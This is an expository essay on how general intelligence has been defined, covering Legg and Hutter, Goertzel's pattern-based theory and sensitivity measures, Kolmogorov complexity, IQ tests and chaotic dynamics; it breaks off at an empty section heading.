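# General intelligence as problem-solving in unpredictable environments, and what IQ-style tests miss

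## What are definitions of general intelligence trying to capture?

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problems, including kinds the problem-solver has never met. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the late nineteenth century, and the public has come to think of it as a single number because of their best-known instrument, the IQ test. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the question later, asking what a machine would have to do to fairly be called intelligent. Neither group has settled on a definition, and the psychologist Robert Sternberg once remarked that there seemed to be nearly as many definitions as experts.

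A comparison by the mathematician Ben Goertzel shows why the question is hard. In *Structure of Intelligence* (1993), he observed that machines could play championship chess and diagnose diseases from symptoms, which most people consider clever. No machine at the time could walk through the streets of New York, which rats did with little difficulty and almost nobody considers clever. Robots have improved a great deal since, but the comparison is still useful because it depends on how the tasks differ. Chess is intricate, but every position is an arrangement of a few kinds of piece under fixed rules, whereas the context on a street keeps changing.

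The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, make a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. So a machine can be skilled at a hard task without being intelligent. Goertzel quotes with approval a 1975 definition by two writers on robotics, Winkless and Browning: "Intelligence is the ability to behave appropriately under unpredictable conditions." He arrived at his own definition by trying to make the vague words "appropriately" and "unpredictable" exact.

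### Agents, environments and goals

The agent is the system whose intelligence is being assessed, such as a person, a rat or a program. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives signals from. For a pedestrian crossing a road, that includes the traffic, the kerb, the other walkers and the ice on the pavement. The goal is what the agent is trying to achieve, which for the pedestrian is reaching the other side unhurt.

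Legg and Hutter illustrate the arrangement with a small gambling game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent and the guess is its action. The apparatus that tosses the coins is the environment, and it shows the agent the coins and pays any winnings. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess "one". If each coin instead lands heads four times in five, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in only 32%, so a player who keeps guessing "one" earns half as much as one who guesses "two". An intelligent player who wasn't told about the bias would eventually notice it from the results and switch.

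In Legg and Hutter's account, an agent learns its goal through reward, a signal that indicates how good its present situation is. Reward generalises the treats a trainer gives a dog for the right behaviour, because a dog can't be told the goal in words as a person can. The agent always seeks more reward, but the environment can attach that reward to any goal, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would be unobservable and would make no practical difference.

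### What the informal definitions share

The same ingredients turn up in definitions that psychologists wrote long before anyone put them in this form. Legg and Hutter gathered more than seventy in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Five of the psychologists give a fair idea of the range:

- Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, placed judgement at the centre and glossed it as good sense, initiative and the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances.
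- Rudolf Pintner wrote of adapting adequately to "relatively new situations in life".
- Walter Bingham wanted the word to mean an organism's ability to solve new problems.
- David Wechsler, whose tests are still in wide use, described a global ability to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with the environment.
- Anne Anastasi described a combination of abilities that a person needs in order to survive and advance within a particular culture.

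All five definitions place an individual in some surroundings, whether described as circumstances, a problem or a culture. They also imply that the individual can do well or badly at something there, although none specifies what. Legg and Hutter find a third common feature, that the surroundings include situations the individual could not have fully anticipated, but the evidence for this is weaker. Pintner and Bingham mention novelty explicitly, whereas Binet only suggests it with the word "adapting", and readers must infer it for themselves from Wechsler's and Anastasi's definitions. The inference is still reasonable, since an individual who knew in advance everything that would happen would have no need to adapt or learn.

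Legg and Hutter distil these features into a working definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They later turn it into a formula, which they call universal intelligence. Goertzel's short definition, achieving complex goals in complex environments, is similar.

The definitions agree partly because Legg and Hutter picked ones that they thought took a similar view. Their larger collection holds others that fit less well. Lewis Terman, who brought Binet's test to America, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. Legg and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to defining "abstract thinking". V. A. C. Henmon included "knowledge possessed", and they ask whether a library is therefore intelligent. Herbert Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity" raises the better question of whether a young child, who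 learns fast but can do little, is more or less intelligent than an adult. Legg and Hutter judge intelligence by how quickly the agent learns, given what the problem allows, because solving a hard problem at once may only show experience, and solving it after trying a vast number of possibilities may take hardly any intelligence.

### Pattern and structure

An agent can learn only if its surroundings contain some regularity, which Goertzel calls a pattern. *Intelligence, Mind and Self-Modification* (Goertzel, 2002) defines a pattern in a thing as a process that produces the thing, at least approximately, and is simpler than the thing. For example, a railway timetable can replace a list of 55 departures with "every twenty minutes from six in the morning until midnight." If the trains run a minute or two late, the phrase reproduces the day's real departures only roughly, but it is still a pattern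 as long as the error is small compared with how much the phrase simplifies the list.

Goertzel (1994), in *Chaotic Logic*, illustrates the idea of a pattern with a picture on a computer screen. One way to specify the picture is to list the colour of every dot, about twenty thousand of them on a screen of that period. If the picture consists of four horizontal stripes, alternately black and white, a short program can instead fill each quarter in turn, and this program is a pattern in the picture. A program can also easily produce similar-looking screens of static, but to reproduce a particular one, it has to list the dots.

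How strong a pattern is depends on how much it saves. Write |x| for the length of the thing, |y| for the length of the program and |z| for the length of the data it works on. The pair of program and data is a pattern in x if together they produce x and

|y| + |z| < |x|.

A pattern's intensity is the fraction of length it saves, 1 − (|y| + |z|)/|x|, where x is the original string, y is the program that rebuilds it and z is the program's data. Goertzel's *Structure of Intelligence* gives the example of a machine that can only find and replace. It can build the 25-character string 1000110001100011000110001 from 11111 by replacing every 1 with 10001. The instruction takes 11 characters in Goertzel's notation and the data take 5, for a total of 16 and a saving of 36%. His full definition can also count the effort of running the program, and his version for approximate patterns adds a penalty that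 grows with the error.

The structure of a thing is the set of all the patterns in it, or in its history if it changes over time. A drawing of a circle beside a square has at least two patterns, the recipe for the circle and the recipe for the square. The structure of a busy street includes the cycle of the traffic lights, drivers' habit of stopping at red, and the increase in traffic around five o'clock. Someone who knows these patterns can cross the street even if they can't predict where any given car will be in a minute.

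### Measuring simplicity

All this leans on the word "simpler", and mathematicians have an exact way to cash it out. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the idea of measuring how complex an object is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols, for a string x of zeros and ones,

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where p is a program, l(p) is its length in bits and U is the reference machine, the idealised general-purpose computer that runs it. K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x.

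A tiny program can generate a string of a trillion zeros by printing 0 a trillion times. The only part of the program that grows with the string is the number of repetitions, and forty bits are enough to write down a trillion. A string of the same length produced by flipping a coin might begin 111010110000010 and continue just as irregularly. In all likelihood, the shortest program for it is a "print" command followed by the entire string, so its complexity is about a trillion bits. Most strings are like this. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but so few programs of n − 10 bits or less that fewer than one string in 500 can have one.

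The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on a string's complexity. In Goertzel's example, a program of length 1,000,000 can produce a very long string on one computer. If a second computer needs a program of length 200,000 to imitate the first, the string's complexity on the second is at most 1,200,000. The extra 200,000 stays the same however long the string gets, so it hardly matters for long strings but can matter a good deal for short ones.

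The measure is highest for pure noise, which most people wouldn't call complex, and Goertzel suggests that "lack of structure" would be a better name for it. No program can compute K for every string. The first ten thousand binary digits of pi look like coin flips to almost anyone, although a short program computes them. Someone who has searched for a pattern and found none can't, in general, be sure that there isn't one.

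### IQ tests and g

An IQ-style test is a set of short, fixed problems. The tester compares a person's total score with the scores of a reference population. Legg and Hutter trace the format to Binet's test of 1905, which had thirty short tasks such as naming parts of the body, counting coins and remembering digits. Binet designed it for children with learning problems and compared each child with others of the same age. Terman's Stanford-Binet adapted the test for Americans. Wechsler later added non-verbal problems because he thought the older tests put deaf people and speakers of other languages at a disadvantage. John Raven's progressive matrices use no words. The subject sees a series of shapes and picks the shape that comes next.

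IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", and the score was originally a quotient. A child of ten who performed like a typical child of twelve had an IQ of 12 divided by 10, times 100, which is 120. The formula never made sense for adults, and test-makers have dropped it. They now give the test to a large sample and convert the results to a bell curve centred on 100, commonly with a standard deviation of 15 in the United States. On that scale, 115 means doing better than about 84% of the reference population, and 130 better than about 98%. The journalist Walter Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned that a numerical result does not make the test a measure like a ruler or a pair of scales. An IQ of 120 is a position in a ranking, and doesn't mean that someone has 20% more intelligence than a person with an IQ of 100.

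People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. For example, people with large vocabularies are, on average, better than most at continuing a series of shapes, though the link is far from perfect. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the common factor behind these positive correlations g, for "general intelligence". In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Edwin Boring (1923) explained to lay readers how a battery of tests measures it. Each test draws on the common factor and on some special ability, such as arithmetic. Adding up scores from enough different tests should roughly cancel out the special abilities, leaving a total that mostly reflects the common factor. Boring compared this factor to the power of an engine, which can be observed only when the engine drives a machine.

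Legg and Hutter report that most psychologists accept that IQ-style tests measure something real. Scores are stable and predict how people will do in school. The dispute is over whether the tests measure intelligence or only a part of it.

### Definition, test and theory

Part of the dispute comes from confusing definitions, tests and theories of intelligence. A definition states what counts as intelligence. A test estimates how much of it a particular agent has. A theory explains what produces it, in terms of brains, mental processes or algorithms. Doctors easily make the same distinctions with fever. A fever is a raised body temperature, a thermometer detects it, and an account of infection and immune response explains what causes it.

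Discussions of intelligence don't always separate definitions from theories. Spearman's g began as a statistical finding about correlations between test scores. The claim that a single underlying ability causes those correlations is a theory, and some psychologists go further and define intelligence as g. L. L. Thurstone's seven primary mental abilities, which include word fluency and spatial visualisation, are also a theory. So is Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to handle new problems, and crystallised intelligence, a person's accumulated knowledge and skill. Goertzel reports Sternberg's complaint that theories of intelligence are not all theories of the same thing. Legg and Hutter try to avoid this problem by treating intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning and planning, whichever of them an agent has, so a creature that achieved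 its goals by some means unknown to humans would also count as intelligent.

Boring deliberately defined intelligence by its tests: "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a provisional rule, though it has long been treated as a joke about psychologists. He called the definition narrow, expected further observation to extend it, and regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word than "intelligence."

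Legg and Hutter argue against defining intelligence by the tests used to measure it, and they draw an analogy with randomness. Mathematicians have an exact definition, under which an infinite sequence of digits is random if it has no significant regularity, meaning that it cannot be significantly compressed. No finite set of tests can certify that a sequence meets this standard. In practice, statisticians check whether ones are as frequent as zeros, whether each pair of digits appears equally often, and so on. A sequence might pass every check and still repeat itself after the first billion digits. If "random" meant "passes these checks", anyone could build a perfectly regular sequence that counted as random. Similarly, if intelligence meant a high score on a given set of problems, a machine that could solve only those problems would count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter conclude that researchers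 should define the concept as cleanly as they can, accept that any test will fall short of it, and work on the tests.

That is good advice if the definition is right, which is easier to establish for randomness than for intelligence. Defining a random sequence as one with no regularity seems different from defining it as one that can't be compressed, but both definitions pick out the same sequences. That is a strong reason to think mathematicians have found a real concept. Definitions of intelligence have not converged in this way. Goertzel starts from nearly the same sentence about goals and environments as Legg and Hutter but ends up with a different formula.

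## What makes an environment unpredictable in detail but predictable in pattern?

Coin tosses and the movements of a crowd leaving a stadium are both unpredictable. Nobody gets better at guessing coin tosses, but a steward who has worked fifty matches handles the crowd better than a newcomer does. In working toward a formula, Goertzel's *Structure of Intelligence* therefore splits unpredictability into four measures. Each is the likely error of a prediction based on something an observer might know about a system.

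### Agent and environment as one system

Goertzel models the agent and the environment as two computers that feed into each other, with time moving in steps. If Sₜ is the agent's state at step t and Eₜ is the environment's, then

Sₜ = f(Sₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁)

Eₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Eₜ₋₁),

where f and g are the rules by which the agent and the environment change. The rules may involve chance. Each of them depends on both states, so the environment isn't a fixed backdrop to what the agent does. A pedestrian steps off the kerb because a car has slowed down, and the driver then brakes harder because the pedestrian has stepped off. Coin-tossing is a special case in which g ignores the agent, since the coins land the same way whatever the player guesses.

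The two states together form a joint state, x, and the two rules form a joint rule, F. At a crossing, x would include the position and speed of every car, the setting of the traffic lights and the state of the pedestrian's mind. F(x) is the joint state one step later, and Fⁿ(x) is the state after n steps. The sequence x, F(x), F²(x) and so on is the system's trajectory. Goertzel assumes for convenience that the number of possible states is finite, but his ideas apply wherever the distance between two states can be defined.

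### Four kinds of sensitivity

The measures use two kinds of distance. The distance between two states, d, is ordinary distance, such as the metres between a car's positions in two versions of the same scene. The distance between two structures, d#, is the total size of the patterns that only one of the two trajectories has. *Structure of Intelligence* defines it so that overlapping patterns don't count twice. If two drawings show the same circle, one beside a square and the other beside a triangle, d# is the combined size of the recipes for the square and the triangle.

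In the formulas, x is the true starting state, and y is any other state that an observer could mistake for it. The number a is the margin of error in the observer's knowledge. T(x) is the trajectory from x over n steps. A large result means the observer will predict badly.

Liapunov sensitivity, which mathematicians studied long before Goertzel, runs from the present state to a later state:

average of d(Fⁿ(x), Fⁿ(y)) over all y with d(x, y) < a.

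Liapunov sensitivity is the average distance from the true outcome after n steps, taken over all starting states within a distance a of the true one. The opening shot in a game of pool has high Liapunov sensitivity, because a change in the cue's angle too small to see alters where every ball comes to rest. In many systems, the largest distance from the true outcome is a·e^(Ln), where L is a constant called the Liapunov exponent. The largest distance is easier to compute than the average, but Goertzel points out that it gives too much weight to unlikely cases when the aim is to guess what will probably happen.

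Structural sensitivity runs from the present state to the later structure:

average of d#(T(x), T(y)) over all y with d(x, y) < a.

An observer who knows roughly where a system starts sometimes cannot predict even the patterns in what follows. *Chaotic Logic* mentions the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats as a case of feedback, in which a product becomes easier to sell the more it has sold. Two markets that differed by a few early customers could have settled on different formats, and their patterns of sales would then have differed for years.

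Reverse structural sensitivity runs from past structure to the next state:

average of d(Fⁿ(x), Fⁿ(y)) over all y with d#(T(x), T(y)) < a.

This observer knows the patterns in the system's history and wants to know exactly what the system will do next. Someone who has watched a crossing for a month still can't predict where the next car will be to within a metre. As written, the formula compares states that already belong to the two histories. To match Goertzel's description, which refers to the immediately future state, it should compare the states one step later.

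Structural-structural sensitivity runs from past structure to future structure. If U(x) is the stretch of m steps that follows T(x), it is the

average of d#(U(x), U(y)) over all y with d#(T(x), T(y)) < a.

An environment is predictable in pattern if similar patterns of past events tend to be followed by similar patterns of later events. Traffic at a road crossing is predictable in this way, at least from one month to the next, because the lights and the rush hour carry on as before.

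Each of these measures applies to a single starting state, and averaging over all starting states gives a value for the whole system. The three formulas that involve structure are reconstructions, because the online text of Goertzel's book has x where the meaning requires y. As printed, they would compare each trajectory with itself and make every distance zero. His explanations in words leave little doubt about what he meant by structural and reverse structural sensitivity. The reconstruction of the structural-structural formula is less certain. It treats m as the length of the future stretch, an inference from the measure's name, K(a,n,m).

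### A short rule that defeats exact forecasts

A standard example from chaos theory shows how prediction in detail can fail while some prediction in pattern survives. Start with a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. The rule is a crude model of an animal population, where x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one. Small populations grow fast, and very crowded ones crash. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by 0.0001:

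| Step | Starting at 0.2000 | Starting at 0.2001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.8235 | 0.0015 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 | 0.0312 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 | 0.1013 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 | 0.7431 |

The gap doubles at each step on average, and 0.0001 doubled thirteen times is 0.82, which is most of the available range, so the doubling can't continue after that. The average gap levels off at about 0.4, the same as between two values picked at random from a long run. By then the starting measurement no longer helps predict the current value.

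Better measurement helps little. *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)* explains that, in general, each equal extension of a forecast requires cutting the initial error by the same factor. In this example, halving the error adds one step. An observer who measured the starting value ten thousand times more accurately would lose track after about 27 steps instead of 13.

School trigonometry explains the doubling. If we write x as sin²θ, with θ between 0 and 90 degrees, then 4x(1 − x) is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle. If the result is more than 90 degrees, subtracting it from 180 brings it back into range without changing x. So an error in the angle doubles at each step until the true and mistaken angles land on opposite sides of 90 degrees and only one is subtracted from 180.

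The same trick shows what remains predictable. Stretching an evenly spread set of angles to twice its width and folding it in half leaves it evenly spread, and the angles of a typical trajectory are spread in this way. The value of x is below 0.25 when the angle is below 30 degrees, which is one third of the range. So a typical trajectory spends one third of its time below 0.25, and an observer can say so about steps 1,000 to 2,000 without any idea of what happens at step 1,500. (A few starting values are exceptions. For example, 0.75 stays at 0.75 for ever.)

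The order of the values also has a regularity, in that a value above 0.75 is never followed by another. Suppose a record of 900 steps uses H for values above 0.75 and L for the rest. About 300 entries will be H, and the L after each of them is redundant. Leaving out those Ls shortens the record to about 600 letters, from which anyone who knows the rule can restore the full record. This is a pattern in Goertzel's sense, since it reproduces the record from something shorter, and a gambler could use it to make money.

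In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel complains that textbook examples of chaos, including this one, are almost entirely unpredictable in structure as well as in detail, whereas brains and ecosystems are "interestingly predictable on the level of structure". He compares such examples with the digits of pi. A short program generates all the digits, but someone who looks only at digits 100,000 to 110,000 will find hardly any other patterns, apart from an occasional run of repeated digits. Similarly, the formula 4x(1 − x) fully explains its output, and there is little else to discover. A pedestrian can learn far more about a street, from the habits of taxi drivers to the effect of rain on the traffic, and most of it doesn't follow from any formula the pedestrian could write down.

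All four of Goertzel's measures also take the rule F as given, while anyone forecasting a real system has to work with a rule that is slightly wrong. *Structural Chaos* (2022) uses "structural" for this different problem, calling a system structurally chaotic if small changes to its equations produce large changes in its behaviour. A group of philosophers, physicists and climate scientists has argued that the problem, which they call the hawkmoth effect, ruins even the probabilities calculated from nonlinear models. One of their arguments uses the logistic equation, the family that includes 4x(1 − x). Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) contest both of the group's lines of argument and point out that the claim, if true, would undermine much of climate science. The dispute matters most for forecasters who derive patterns from a model. Someone who counts how often x falls below 0.25 doesn't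 need the equation, although the count is a guide to the future only while the real rule stays the same.

### Clocks and coins

A clock is predictable in both detail and pattern. If it is a minute fast today, it will be about a minute fast next week, so a small error about its state stays small, and its hands keep repeating the same cycle. An agent whose success depended only on the clock could learn that cycle once and never need to learn anything again. In *Chaotic Logic*, Goertzel argues that doing well in highly predictable surroundings demands very little of an agent, which is why he wants some unpredictability in the environment.

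Tosses of a fair coin are a harder case. Each toss is unpredictable, but in a thousand tosses the number of heads will be between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. Knowing this doesn't help anyone guess individual tosses, even though coin tosses seem to have the combination Goertzel is after. A guesser will be right about half the time whether they always say heads, alternate, or follow a system based on a million earlier tosses.

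The same statistics are useful to someone with a different goal. A stallholder who pays a pound for every head can keep £531 in the till for a thousand tosses and will rarely run short. Whether the coin's regularity is worth learning therefore depends on the agent's goal. A regularity can also be real but irrelevant. If the tosses come exactly ten seconds apart, the guesser can predict when each one will happen but not how it will land. So an environment that calls for intelligence must have patterns that bear on the agent's goal. None of Goertzel's four measures involves goals, which he introduces separately when he defines intelligence.

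His definition of a pattern partly answers this question. "Half the tosses are heads" is not a pattern in a record of fair tosses, because it doesn't help anyone write the record more briefly. But if a coin lands heads four times in five, the record of its tosses can be compressed to about 72% of its original length, and someone who always guesses heads will be right 80% of the time.

But the fair coin also exposes a weakness in the measures. *Chaotic Logic* notes that the structural distance between two random things is zero, since neither has any structure that the other could lack. Two long records of fair tosses are thus structurally the same, so the coin has very low structural-structural sensitivity, and its future structure is formally perfectly predictable because there will be none. A low score can mean that past patterns continue, as at the crossing, or that there were never any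 patterns. Structural sensitivity doesn't separate the coin from the clock either, because it is low for both. Anyone using the measures to find environments that reward learning would also have to check that the environment has a good deal of structure.

### The conjecture about brains, societies and ecosystems

Goertzel conjectures that real self-organising systems, such as brains, societies and ecosystems, have high Liapunov, structural and reverse structural sensitivity but much lower structural-structural sensitivity. If so, an observer could learn something about the structure of their future by studying the structure of their past, but "by tracking or attempting to predict specific events one will get nowhere."

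Past patterns can tell an observer a lot about future patterns even when the present state tells them little, because a history can reveal things that a slightly blurred snapshot leaves out. For example, two crossings might look the same in a photograph but develop quite different queues because their lights are on different timers. An hour of watching would make the difference in timing obvious.

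*Chaotic Logic* extends the idea from time to space. An environment is structurally predictable if patterns in one part of it help to predict patterns in other parts, and patterns at one time help to predict patterns at another. A visitor who has learned to cross the road in one district of a city can cross one in the next, although no two streets are alike.

Goertzel's conjecture is a guess about what researchers will find once they understand how self-organisation and unpredictability are related. He gives no proof or measurements, and says that even the relations among his four measures are unexplored. The relevant evidence is indirect.

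Weather is the most familiar natural example of a system that is unpredictable in detail but predictable in pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the popular image of a butterfly in Argentina whose wingbeat leads to a tornado in Texas three weeks later. Anyone can forecast that July in Texas will be hotter than January, even though the weather on a particular afternoon next year can't be forecast. Weather is weaker support for the claim about self-organisation, because the seasons come from the Earth's regular orbit. The rush hour similarly owes a good deal to fixed working hours. In both cases, the pattern may be predictable largely because something regular drives the system from outside.

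Goertzel's example from the brain is Walter Freeman's model of the olfactory cortex, which processes smells. *Chaotic Logic* describes how Freeman wrote equations for a reptile's olfactory cortex and simulated them on a computer. The activity settles into a strange attractor, a set of states within which the system fluctuates irregularly and which it doesn't leave. Freeman's attractor has many "wings", one for each smell the animal recognises. When a new smell arrives, the activity wanders around the attractor and then stays in one wing. An observer couldn't predict the exact activity from moment to moment, but could predict that it would end up in one of a limited number of patterns, which is the kind of order the conjecture requires. The model covers only one small part of the brain, and Goertzel doesn't report calculating any of the four sensitivities for it.

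A more general argument starts from the existence of minds. Goertzel holds that perception works by recognising patterns, so if past patterns were no guide to future ones, "mind has no chance of predicting anything." Since people and animals evidently do predict things, their surroundings can't be highly sensitive in the structural-structural sense. The argument is sound, but it covers only the patterns that people and animals use. An ecosystem could have a few dependable regularities, such as where the water is in the dry season, while the rest of its structure is quite unpredictable.

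Societies are the most doubtful of Goertzel's three examples. In his model, the environment's next state depends on the agent, and a society consists largely of other agents who are also looking for patterns. Drivers who notice that a back road is empty at five o'clock start using it, and soon it is no longer empty. Investors who spot a regular rise in a share price buy ahead of it, which tends to remove it. Other social patterns get stronger when people act on them, such as the habit of driving on the left in Britain. Whether past structure is a good guide therefore depends on the pattern, and also on how far ahead one looks. A city's traffic patterns in 1900 would have been a good guide to its traffic in 1901 but a poor one in 2000, and the conjecture doesn't specify a period.

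The sensitivity scores also can't all be compared directly, because Liapunov and reverse structural sensitivity are distances between states, while structural and structural-structural sensitivity are distances between sets of patterns. Goertzel doesn't propose a common scale, but dividing each score by the average distance for two randomly chosen starting points would provide one. A result near 1 would mean that the observer's knowledge was useless, and a result near 0 that it was nearly sufficient. For the rule 4x(1 − x) and an error of 0.0001, the Liapunov figure would climb to about 1 by the thirteenth step. For the fair coin, the structural-structural figure would be undefined (zero divided by zero), because there is no structure to predict.

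The measures that involve structure are also uncomputable in their full form. Finding d# means listing every pattern in two trajectories, and no program can do that in general. Goertzel therefore counts only the patterns in some computable set C. *Structure of Intelligence* suggests several such sets, the simplest of which contains only repeated sequences. A larger one adds repetitions within repetitions, which is close to Lempel-Ziv data compression. Even larger sets allow logical formulas with up to a fixed number of operations. He argues that such a limit is realistic because no brain can work with formulas of unlimited complexity.

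The drawback is that the answer depends on the choice of C. The digits of pi are indistinguishable from coin tosses if C contains only repetitions, but completely regular if C includes the program that generates them. So an environment can be predictable in pattern for one agent but not for another, which Goertzel would accept. In *Structure of Intelligence* he remarks that to a creature used to living in interstellar space and inside stars, our surroundings might seem as predictable as chess seems to us.

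With C fixed, a researcher could calculate all four sensitivities for a simulated brain or ecosystem by running it repeatedly from slightly different starting states. Nobody can restart a real society, so the best available substitute would be to search the records for periods that resembled each other and compare what followed.

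## How does Goertzel turn this into a definition of intelligence?

The four sensitivity measures precisely define "unpredictable", one of two vague words in the criterion Goertzel took from Winkless and Browning's *Robots on your doorstep* (1978). (Goertzel dates the book to 1975, but its copyright date is 1978.) To define intelligence, he also needed to precisely define the other word, "appropriately".

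Goertzel preferred Winkless and Browning's criterion to one from engineering. *Structure of Intelligence* quotes a textbook by Aleksander and Hanna, which calls a machine's behaviour intelligent if the machine learns from training data in some context and then acts correctly on new data from the same context. A program that has learned to read handwritten postcodes from ten thousand envelopes, and can read the next one, would pass. Goertzel thought this was on the right track but too narrow, because such a program is helpless once the context changes, whereas Winkless and Browning's wording doesn't limit intelligence to a single context.

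### Appropriateness as a function

Goertzel first gives every situation a score, A(Sₜ, Eₜ₋₁), for how appropriate the agent's state is, given the state of the environment a moment before. For a pedestrian, A might be high on the far pavement and very low in front of a lorry. He leaves open what the score stands for, but mentions two possible meanings, survival value and the power an agent gains from an action. Either way, choosing an appropriate action becomes an optimisation problem, which means finding whatever makes a function as large as possible. This suited his view that nearly all the computational problems a mind faces can be put in this form.

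The next step is to measure how well an agent maximises A when conditions are unpredictable. The online text of the book has lost some symbols here, but the most natural reading is a product of three numbers, a × b × c, where a is how accurately the agent maximises A, b is the proportion of environments in which it does so, and c is the sensitivity of those environments. An agent that gets 80% of the best possible result in half of the environments whose sensitivity is 0.6 on some scale would have a product of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. The same agent might get 60% of the best result in a larger share of environments, which gives it another product, so Goertzel also needs a way to combine the products. He describes this only as "some measure of size".

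As it stands, this would give a stone full marks for accuracy on some functions. If A has the same value whatever happens, every action is equally appropriate and nothing can go wrong. Goertzel's Definition 4.5 therefore multiplies success by difficulty and takes the best result over all possible functions:

intelligence = maximum over all A of (success at maximising A) × (computational complexity of optimising A).

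Computational complexity is roughly the amount of computing needed to find the best action. When A is constant, this takes almost no computing, so the stone no longer gets any credit.

The formula has four versions, one for each kind of sensitivity. Goertzel defines general intelligence as the average of the Liapunov, structural and reverse structural versions. He leaves out the structural-structural version because he believes no agent could score highly on it.

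### A forager and the weather

His reason is that intelligence needs an environment that is neither fully predictable nor fully random. An example shows both limits. An animal lives in a valley with two feeding sites, A and B, and has time to visit one each day. Storms come at random on half of all days. On the day after a storm, the food is at B with probability 0.8 and otherwise at A. After a calm day, the probabilities are reversed. The animal's behaviour is appropriate if it finds the food.

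An animal that always goes to site A eats on 20% of the days that follow storms and 80% of the days that follow calm weather, or 50% of days overall. Going back to wherever the food was yesterday is no better. Each day's location depends on the previous day's weather, which has no connection with the weather the day before that, so the food is in the same place two days running only half the time. But an animal that goes to site B after storms and site A after calm days eats 80% of the time, and no strategy can beat that, because the rest is chance.

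The regularity is a faint pattern in Goertzel's sense. A list of the food's locations alone looks like a record of coin tosses, and nobody could shorten it. A combined record of weather and food takes two binary digits a day, one for each. Anyone who knows the rule can compress the food's digit to an average of about 0.72, which brings the total to 1.72 and shortens the record by 14%. Although that reduction is small, knowing the rule raises the animal's success from 50% to 80%.

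The animal can also learn the rule itself. There are only two sites, so even an unsuccessful visit reveals where the food was. If the animal chooses the site that had food after the last day with the same weather, it eats 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If it chooses the site that had food after most of the last five such days, it eats 77% of the time, and a longer memory brings it closer to 80%. This matches the procedure that *Chaotic Logic* attributes to intelligent systems generally. They recognise patterns in the past, store them, and predict the future by assuming that some of the patterns will roughly continue.

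With different numbers, intelligence would be unnecessary or useless. If storms came exactly every other day and the food always followed the rule, the animal could alternate between the sites without checking the weather. If the food was equally likely to be at either site whatever the weather, every strategy would succeed half the time, so intelligence wouldn't help. A high score on the structural-structural version would require success in environments of this second kind, where past patterns don't help predict later ones.

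The claim about noise is hard to dispute, since an agent can only succeed there by luck. The claim about clockwork is weaker, because a predictable problem can still be difficult. A driver with forty parcels to deliver, in a town where the traffic never varies, can predict the length of any route exactly. But there are about 8 × 10⁴⁷ possible orders for the deliveries, and finding the shortest takes a lot of ingenuity. That ingenuity doesn't count as intelligence under the 1993 formula, because an environment with zero sensitivity makes the whole product zero, however large the difficulty term.

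### What the later versions changed

*Chaotic Logic*, published a year later, partly fixes this. It defines intelligence as the ability to optimise complex functions of complex environments, and the functions can be anything from finding a mate to building a transistor. Goertzel writes the effectiveness of a set of actions X in an environment E as f(X,E). The agent wants the X that makes f largest, but it never has complete information about E, so it has to estimate E first and then look for the best X given the estimate. In the valley, X is the choice of site and E includes the weather.

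Goertzel adds the condition that the function must be complex, or subtly patterned, meaning that the payoff of different actions varies unpredictably in detail but has some structure that an agent can learn. The delivery round meets this condition. Swapping two stops can change the distance by an amount that is hard to guess, yet good routes have features in common, such as visiting neighbouring stops one after another. The driver's problem therefore meets half of the 1994 definition's requirements, because its function is complex but its environment is simple.

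The short definition leaves out the arithmetic. It has no terms for accuracy or for the proportion of environments, and it doesn't multiply by difficulty or average three scores. It describes the kind of problem that calls for intelligence but provides no way to decide which of two agents has more of it.

In *From Complexity to Creativity*, Goertzel (1997) replaced functions with goals, and wrote of achieving "complex goals in difficult-to-predict environments". He kept both conditions, so goals and environments had to be unpredictable in detail and fairly predictable in pattern. A goal need not rank every pair of outcomes, whereas the function A of 1993 ranked all situations by giving each one a number. For example, an animal might prefer being fed and rested to being hungry and tired, but have no preference between being fed and tired and being hungry and rested.

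By 2002 the definition had become "the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment". Goertzel credited it to his 1993 book, although the chapter that defines intelligence there uses different words. The 2002 version no longer explicitly required unpredictability, the condition Goertzel had taken from Winkless and Browning. In 1994 "complex" had implied unpredictability, but his later definition of the word doesn't. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) defines complexity as having a rich variety of patterns. An astronomical clock with dials for the moon, the tides and the planets has many patterns, so it counts as a complex environment under this definition even though it runs with perfect regularity.

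In the 2002 version, all else being equal, an agent's intelligence increases with the total complexity of the goals it can achieve and the complexity of the environments in which it achieves them. The 1993 version counted only the agent's best function.

### Specialists and scramblers

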